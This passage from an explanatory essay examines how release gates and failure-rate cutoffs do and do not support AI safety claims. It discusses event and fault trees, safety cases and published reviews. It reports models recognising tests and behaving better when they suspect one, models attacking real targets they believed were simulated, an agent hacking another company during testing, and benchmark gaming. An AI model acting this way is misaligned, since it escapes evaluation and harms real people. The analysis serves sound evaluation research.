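measured failure rate = (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test) × failure rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model never fails when it classifies a task as a test, and fails 5% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 70% of test runs as tests, its measured failure rate is 1.5% and it passes a 2% cutoff. If it classifies only 10% of real tasks as tests, its failure rate in use is 4.5%.

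The obvious remedy is to count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If a newer model had 40 such runs and attacked in none of them, the 95% upper bound would be about 7%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. That would be good evidence of a real improvement, as long as those 40 scenarios were no less tempting than the others and the model had no unwritten suspicions. The second condition is hard to check. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it at least partly as a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, or the model may have left a lot out of its written reasoning. xAI's auditing tool recorded stated awareness of being tested in 9% of Grok 4.20's scenarios, and the company concedes that this doesn't rule out unstated awareness.

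Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also reasoned that the people it was attacking in July were simulated, but they were real. Some of its grounds were poor. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

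Test awareness therefore weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Mythos 5's 60% rate is strong evidence of a fault, because the model hardly ever mentioned an alignment test when it attacked. If a model often suspects a test, a rate near 0% could mean either that the developer has fixed the fault or that the model recognizes the test.

The AISI results come from hacking exercises with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply elsewhere. The camera company has much less to worry about. A test question about wall mounts looks exactly like a customer's question, especially if a customer wrote it, and the model gains nothing by inventing an answer only when it is unobserved. Toxicity tests are easier for a model to recognize, because a prompt written to provoke abuse often looks like a test.

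### From a fault to harm

The fifth belief, that fewer failures means less harm, sounds too obvious to check. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers do check it, with diagrams called event trees and fault trees, and Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same. An event tree starts from a failure and follows what could happen next. For the camera company, with invented numbers, it might run as follows:

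1. The assistant gives 12,000 unfaithful answers in a month, out of a million.
2. One in five is about something the customer might act on, which leaves 2,400.
3. Half of those customers act before they learn the truth, which leaves 1,200.
4. One in ten of them loses money that they can't get back, or 120 people.

The company can reduce the number of people who lose money without changing the failure rate. If every answer linked to the relevant help page, and half of the customers who would have acted on a wrong answer checked the page first, 60 people would lose money instead of 120. The release gate result would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the assistant started making the same number of errors about batteries instead of paint colors.

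A fault tree starts with a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a customer charges a recalled battery and it catches fire. The assistant may have invented the claim that the battery was safe, faithfully repeated an outdated help page, or declined to answer, leaving the customer to guess. Only the first counts as unfaithful. The company could reduce its rate of unfaithful answers to zero and the fire could still happen, so it also needs somebody to keep the help pages correct.

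The steps are much harder to fill in for toxicity. A scorer that sees only the text gives an insult the same score whether it appears in a novelist's dialogue, where it harms nobody, or is sent to a frightened teenager, where it may do real damage. Developers also get no figure afterwards for the harm done. A developer can reasonably believe that less abuse is better without knowing whether going from 0.2% to 0.1% prevents ten serious harms or none.

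Trees also include only the dangers that somebody thought of, so Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a list of categories. In one of their examples, a model that can read very long documents might help with a biological weapon by using papers that the user supplies, even if its developer had kept such knowledge out of its training. A risk assessment that considered only the training would then have to be redone.

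### A safety conclusion that doesn't rest on behavior scores

Large developers sometimes need to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and a low failure rate on test prompts is far from enough to show that. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case about misaligned models as a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's alignment tests are one of four supports for the last claim. The others concern experience with earlier models and the training process. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

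METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

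The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The older terms of the review also let the company veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning is still useful because it avoids most of the problems above. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter much whether the test prompts were realistic or whether the model behaved better than usual during testing. But evaluators still have to measure the model's abilities correctly, which is difficult if the model has a reason to hide them.

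An argument of this kind also stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capabilities, along with experience of previous models. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Developers who have relied on their models' limited capabilities will need another argument for safety, and behavior tests aren't ready to provide one. In its March review, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested may have weakened Anthropic's alignment results and that the tests had missed some misbehavior.

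The camera company can use the same kind of argument on a small scale. Its assistant can only display text, not issue refunds, change an account or unlock a camera, which limits the damage even if the true failure rate is five times the measured one. If the company later lets the assistant issue refunds, the assistant's faithfulness score will stay the same, but the team will lose one of its best reasons to think the assistant is safe.

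### What gates are good for

Gates are much better at detecting change than at proving safety. Most of the doubts above are about what the absolute number means, which matters less when comparing two versions. If the camera company's search step starts fetching the wrong pages, the assistant will probably fail the gate within the hour, before any customer sees the problem.

A gate also produces a list of bad answers that people can read and argue about. Without it, a manager with a launch date can dismiss a complaint about the warranty as an anecdote. When a model fails the gate, someone has to delay the release or sign an exception. xAI's published results also give readers specific evidence to discuss. Because xAI ran the same test on both models and published the worse result, readers know that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse more often than Grok 4 when instructions encouraged it.

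There is little public evidence that gates have prevented harm. The best case is probably OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since test results led the company to give up a more capable model. But nobody can measure the harm Astra would have done if customers had used it. Some other interventions were not triggered by gates. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development, after an agent under testing had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, the month before. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the hack surprised officials. The pause in Astra's development earlier that month followed a test result, but the test measured hacking ability, not behavior.

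A company can collect better evidence about its own gate by running each blocked version on a sample of live questions, without showing customers the answers, and having people label them. Suppose 3% of the blocked version's answers are unfaithful, compared with 1.5% of the live version's, and the repair takes two weeks, during which customers receive 500,000 answers. The gate has prevented about 7,500 unfaithful answers. If the blocked version's rate is only 1%, the gate has caused 2,500 extra unfaithful answers by keeping the worse version live. After a dozen blocks, the company would know whether its gate was helping.

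Large developers could publish the same kind of comparison, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why outsiders need it. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, thinks talk of auditing safety claims is premature when the claims are too vague to check. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it. For a release gate, that would mean publishing the failed answers and the criteria as well as the percentage.

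### Where a cutoff comes closest to a safety claim

A cutoff best supports a safety claim when people can check whether a fault occurred, the test resembles real use, few people gain by causing failures, and the harm is limited and easy to count. Faithfulness in a narrow product comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but toxicity in a general assistant doesn't.

| | Unfaithful answers from the camera company's assistant | Toxic answers from a general assistant |
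|---|---|---|
| Checking the fault | A reader compares each claim with a few passages | Readers disagree, partly because of who they are |
| Test prompts | The company can sample real customer questions about a few products | Uses range from homework to horror fiction, and new ones keep appearing |
| Behavior under test | A test question looks like any other question | A provocative prompt often looks like a test |
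| People who want a failure | A few, such as a customer after a written promise of a refund | Many, some of them just for fun |
| Harm | Mostly money, which the company can often repay | Depends on the reader and the situation, and rarely comes to light |

A customer who wants a refund is a real weakness in the first column. They could keep prompting the assistant until it writes that the warranty covers theft, then send a screenshot to the support department. The company can deal with this outside the model, for instance by stating that only the printed warranty is binding, if the law allows it. The developer of a general assistant has no similar way to take back an abusive message.

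Some faults, such as misquoted prices, suit a numeric limit even better than unfaithful answers do. Ordinary software can check each price the assistant quotes against the price list before the customer sees it, so the company needs no judge model or sample and can set the limit at zero. Numeric limits are very poorly suited to agents deceiving users or acting without permission, because these faults are hard to define, the model may recognize the test, and a single failure can be serious.

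A toxicity cutoff is still useful for noticing when a new version of a general assistant gets worse. The camera company can go further, as long as it says what its number covers. It could tell a large customer that it is 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers to questions like last quarter's contain a claim that the help pages don't support. It could add that the assistant can't spend anyone's money and that staff check a random sample of live answers every week. The developer of a general assistant would have trouble relying on last quarter's questions, because users may ask for new kinds of things next quarter.
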